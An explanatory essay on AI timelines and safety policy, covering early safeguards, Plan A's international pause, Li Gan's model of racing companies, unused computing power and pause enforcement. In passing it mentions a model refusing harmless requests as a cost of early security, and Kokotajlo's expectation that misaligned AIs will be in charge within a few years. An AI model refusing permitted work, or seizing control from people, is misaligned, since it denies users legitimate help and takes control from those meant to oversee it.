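A large buffer can put safeguards in place too early if progress is slower than expected. If the company that needs 18 months to prepare expects ability to double every 4.7 months, it sets its alarm at a fourteenth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time turns out to be 8 months, the alarm goes off almost 31 months before the danger, and the safeguards are ready about a year too soon. For that year, the company pays for security it doesn't yet need, and its model may refuse some harmless requests.

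The opposite mistake is to expect 8 months and get 4.7. The company would set the alarm at about a fifth of the dangerous level, get less than 11 months of warning, and have to pause for more than seven months or go without the safeguard. When the danger is a weapon that could kill millions of people, a year of unnecessary security is a much less serious mistake than this one, but that may not be true for a capability that could cause only modest harm.

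Mandatory testing costs money and also carries political risks. Clark worried that strict rules would provoke a backlash if the danger did not appear, and he saw the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a preview. He had a similar worry about dramatic public demonstrations of how people might misuse AI. Officials may ignore the next warning if the predicted misuse never happens, and an overly convincing demonstration may inspire someone to attempt the misuse it shows.

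Early preparations can also go out of date. If Zero Energy did not last a year, a cyber range built in 2026 will be of little use in 2040. The people who built it may still be useful, because they have learned how to design realistic tests and get the best performance out of a model. A government that thinks the danger is distant should therefore spend more on keeping a small group of skilled testers and less on stockpiling tests. Laws will also last longer if they require companies to prevent a stated harm than if they prescribe a technique that works on current models.

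Regulators can keep the cost of testing low by giving every advanced model a simple test and requiring a thorough one only when the result is worrying. Suppose the simple test costs $100,000, the thorough one costs $5 million, and companies release 20 advanced models a year. The total cost is then $2 million in a year when no result is worrying and $102 million in a year when all of them are. People who expect dangerous AI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 could both accept this rule, as long as the thorough test and the staff to run it are ready when the first worrying result comes in.

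## Do safety decisions themselves change timelines and takeoff speed?

A pause, a test that holds up a release, or a ban on fully automated AI research would delay the events that forecasters are trying to date, so a timeline is partly a prediction of what people will choose. For example, Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, but only "if we do not slow." He was speaking as a private citizen in a mid-November interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

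Suppose the chance of superintelligence within a year is one in three if companies carry on as they are, but 2% if governments make them slow down. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown should put the overall chance of superintelligence within a year at about 25%. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 75%, the overall chance falls to about 10%, even without any news about the technology.

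Slowing AI down would change when advanced AI arrives, so a government that wants a reliable date before deciding whether to do so is partly waiting for a forecast of its own decision. It would do better to ask for two forecasts, one that assumes it slows AI down and one that assumes it doesn't. This would also be fairer to forecasters, because a single forecast that persuades people to slow down will look mistaken when AI arrives later than predicted.

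### How safety work changes the pace

Many people inside AI companies think people can choose how fast AI develops. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) describes an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

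AI development may also slow if people can't trust AI, a possibility Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed in their conversation with Patel. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. But suppose people insist on checking all of the AI's work, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work themselves. Research can then go at most five times as fast as before, however many copies of the AI there are.

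This brake probably slows safety research more than capability research, which is the opposite of what is desirable. A company can often see whether a new training method improves a model's scores without trusting the AI that invented it. As *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes, safety research has such scores for many known faults but not for its harder tasks. The brake would also weaken as alignment improved, because people who trusted their AI researchers would check their work less, so success in alignment could make takeoff faster.

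Some safety techniques speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. It makes models more likely to do what users ask, and it helped turn them into commercial products, whose revenue pays for more computing power. A reliable monitor could have the same effect if it led companies to give AI agents more work.

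### Plan A

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but he also helped write a scenario in which it does not arrive before 2040. The two are consistent because the first is a forecast and the second is mainly a recommendation. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the world delays superintelligence through an international deal. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the main steps:

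1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
2. Each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited ones.
3. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, both countries pause frontier development.
4. In 2040, they start again.

Companies also publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

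Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario assumes the government does what the authors recommend. They wrote it as a story because many policies that sound good prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They do intend the events after the deal as a prediction.

The plan's main weakness is its 2029 starting date. If Kokotajlo's current forecast is right, superintelligence will arrive about two years before the deal. The AI Futures Project chose 2029 because its story needed a date, and would like something similar much sooner. But if the deal has to come in 2027, the two countries have only months to negotiate it and train inspectors.

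### The case for moving early

Sam Altman's argument that a delay lets unused computing power build up, and so makes takeoff faster, points in the opposite direction from Plan A. Two further claims turn it into a case for moving early:

- A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments can respond to dangers they can see.
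- Few companies lead the field today, so they can coordinate more easily than a larger group could later.

It may therefore be worth reaching human-level AI sooner if that makes takeoff slower. But the small number of leading companies is an equally good reason to agree on a slowdown now. The argument for hurrying also fails if takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, because hurrying would then bring takeoff forward without slowing it.

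### A model of companies that race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what happens when companies choose their own pace in the period from the automated coder to AI that beats experts. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to use for capability research. They use 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

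Computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the amount spent on research doubles its speed, and by the end of takeoff, better AI makes research ten times as fast for the same computing power. Using a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety research steadily adds knowledge that reduces both dangers.

Gan adds up the danger month by month, so a 1% danger each month comes to 12% over a year. Slowing down is worthwhile for a company only if one more month of delay cuts this total by enough. With three companies, the required cut is

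3r + 2κπ

where r is the monthly cost of being paid later (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market (7.5%), and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (one half). The total is about 8.3%.

A catastrophe at one company would ruin all three, but each company considers only its own third of the damage. The loss from a later payoff therefore counts three times as much in its decision about whether to delay. Each company also considers the prize it might lose to a rival. If one rule sets the same pace for every company, neither problem arises, and a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the total risk by 0.25%.

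| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each company chooses, but there is no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

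If just one company slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. More companies make the race worse: the chance is 53% with two and 81% with four or five. This supports coordinating while there are few leaders. Plan A would let dozens of companies catch up, but this need not worsen the race. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could then get ahead. In practice, some would publish late or keep their best ideas secret, and part of the race would return.

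The model also estimates how much companies speed up the race when safety research improves. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. The safety research is still worth doing, but about a quarter of its benefit is lost.

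Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord might reduce the danger through better safety work, but each company would still have the same reason to race.

### What if takeoff takes twice as long?

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the 18 months. Gan then set κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The 6% is a result, but it depends on the project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. It also depends on computing power growing about 2,900-fold in 69 months. Without that growth, a company that spent 0.06% of its computing power on research would take far longer to finish.

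Gan repeats the exercise with a 36-month takeoff. The common rule now stretches takeoff to 84 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 4%. With at most a year's delay, the chance is 43%, so racing remains far more dangerous than coordination.

That ranking was hardly in doubt, because Gan proves that a common rule leads to slower development than a race whenever a month's delay prevents more danger when companies are moving faster. The proof doesn't depend on the length of takeoff. The chance of catastrophe from racing also stays at 75%, but only because Gan readjusted the model to produce that number.

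In another version, Gan keeps κ at its old value. Racing companies then take 39 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 66%. But Gan still assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies spend half their computing power on research, so the model can't show how much safer a slow takeoff would be.

A stricter test changes only how quickly research improves AI, and keeps the dangers and the rate of safety learning from the 18-month version. Gan's equations then give a 36-month takeoff at full speed about a 35% chance of catastrophe. People are exposed to powerful AI for longer, but the extra safety knowledge lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it. The readjustment therefore hides what may be the largest benefit of a slow takeoff. The 35% still depends on Gan's assumption that safety research progresses equally fast every month, regardless of what AI is available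 to study.

### What happens to the unused computing power?

The same equations can test the argument for moving early. Suppose companies pause capability research for a year when the automated coder arrives, while their computing power quadruples. Research is then twice as fast when they restart, and takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays AI that outperforms experts by only about five months. After a five-year pause, computing power would be about 1,000 times as great, and takeoff would last about a month.

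Altman's argument is therefore right about takeoff speed, but the pause still reduces risk. If companies restart at full speed after a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 52%, compared with 75% without a pause. They could lower it further by keeping some of the new hardware out of capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The chance of catastrophe is then 40%. A plan for a pause should also specify how fast companies may use the stored-up hardware afterwards.

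The year's pause followed by a full-speed restart adds 12 months before takeoff and removes nearly seven months from takeoff. People therefore learn more about safety by moving early only if they learn at least 1.8 times as much in a month of takeoff as in a month of waiting. That is plausible, since researchers learn a lot from more capable models. But they would already have the automated coder to study during this pause, which reduces the advantage of moving early.

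Hardware might not keep accumulating during a pause, either. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would frighten investors and probably end the AI boom, so computing power would grow only as chips improved, which is slower. If computing power then doubled every two years, a one-year pause would make research only about 19% faster at the restart. wolajacy sees this as a reason not to pause, because progress might be hard to start again. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks AI development is unlikely to stop for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

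### Could a five-year pause last?

Plan A also depends on two rivals keeping their agreement. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader therefore has time to notice a secret project and respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret project would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

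With less time to respond, countries need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. Once the time falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them:

| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain from keeping it |
| --- | --- |
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
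| Monitoring costs twice as much | They don't gain even at the start |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so none of these terms would be enough alone. The numbers depend on assumed national interests, so they don't prove that a five-year pause is impossible. The problem is that computing power keeps growing. If inspectors can count chips, a deal could also limit how many new ones each country installs. A secret project would then have fewer chips to use, and there would be less unused hardware at the restart. The limit would also cost chipmakers and AI users a great deal, and governments would have to accept that for years.

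### Pause now or later?

Kokotajlo considers an early intelligence explosion much more likely than Erdil does, but they agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both think civilisation needs a sensible plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. However, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

Christiano wants AI companies to pause now. Patel reports that they would stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a stricter condition, that the pause last until alignment is ready as well. That could take much longer,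 because Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a pause that one company could begin alone. The company would stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. This limits what the company can lose. Judging by Gan's 57%, a company acting alone would probably not achieve very much, but Irving's pause is meant to persuade the others to join.

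Erdil's forecast alone doesn't explain why he would wait. Take a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years for Kokotajlo and 15% for Erdil. If both thought that half of such explosions would end in disaster, the chance of disaster would be 25% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 7.5% on Erdil's. Most people would still want to stop a technology with a 7.5% chance of ending in disaster within three years.

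His view of how AIs will treat people could explain it. Suppose he thought only one explosion in 20 would end in disaster. The chance of disaster would then be under 1% on his own forecast, and only 2.5% on Kokotajlo's. These figures are invented, but Patel does report a disagreement about how well people will be treated by AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink them, and about whether it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially.

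Erdil could also share Kokotajlo's fears and still think a pause would work better later. Patel published the conversation under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause the public doesn't understand might collapse early and be hard to repeat. But waiting for people to understand is reasonable only if there is probably enough time, so this part of the dispute does depend on the forecast.

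Grace's case for stopping dangerous AI soon depends much less on when superintelligence arrives. She thinks regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little. As with Holly Elmore's case for an indefinite pause, someone could accept this without expecting superintelligence next year, but they would still have to believe that powerful AI is likely to be dangerous.

Christiano's worry about theft, by contrast, doesn't require AIs to be hostile, since a stolen superintelligence that obeyed its new owners could also be disastrous. His argument for a pause depends on time being short. If superintelligence may be a year away, companies may not be able to secure their models in time unless they stop improving them. On Erdil's forecast, they could probably improve their security while research continued. Someone who shares that forecast can therefore support all of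 Christiano's security work without supporting the pause.
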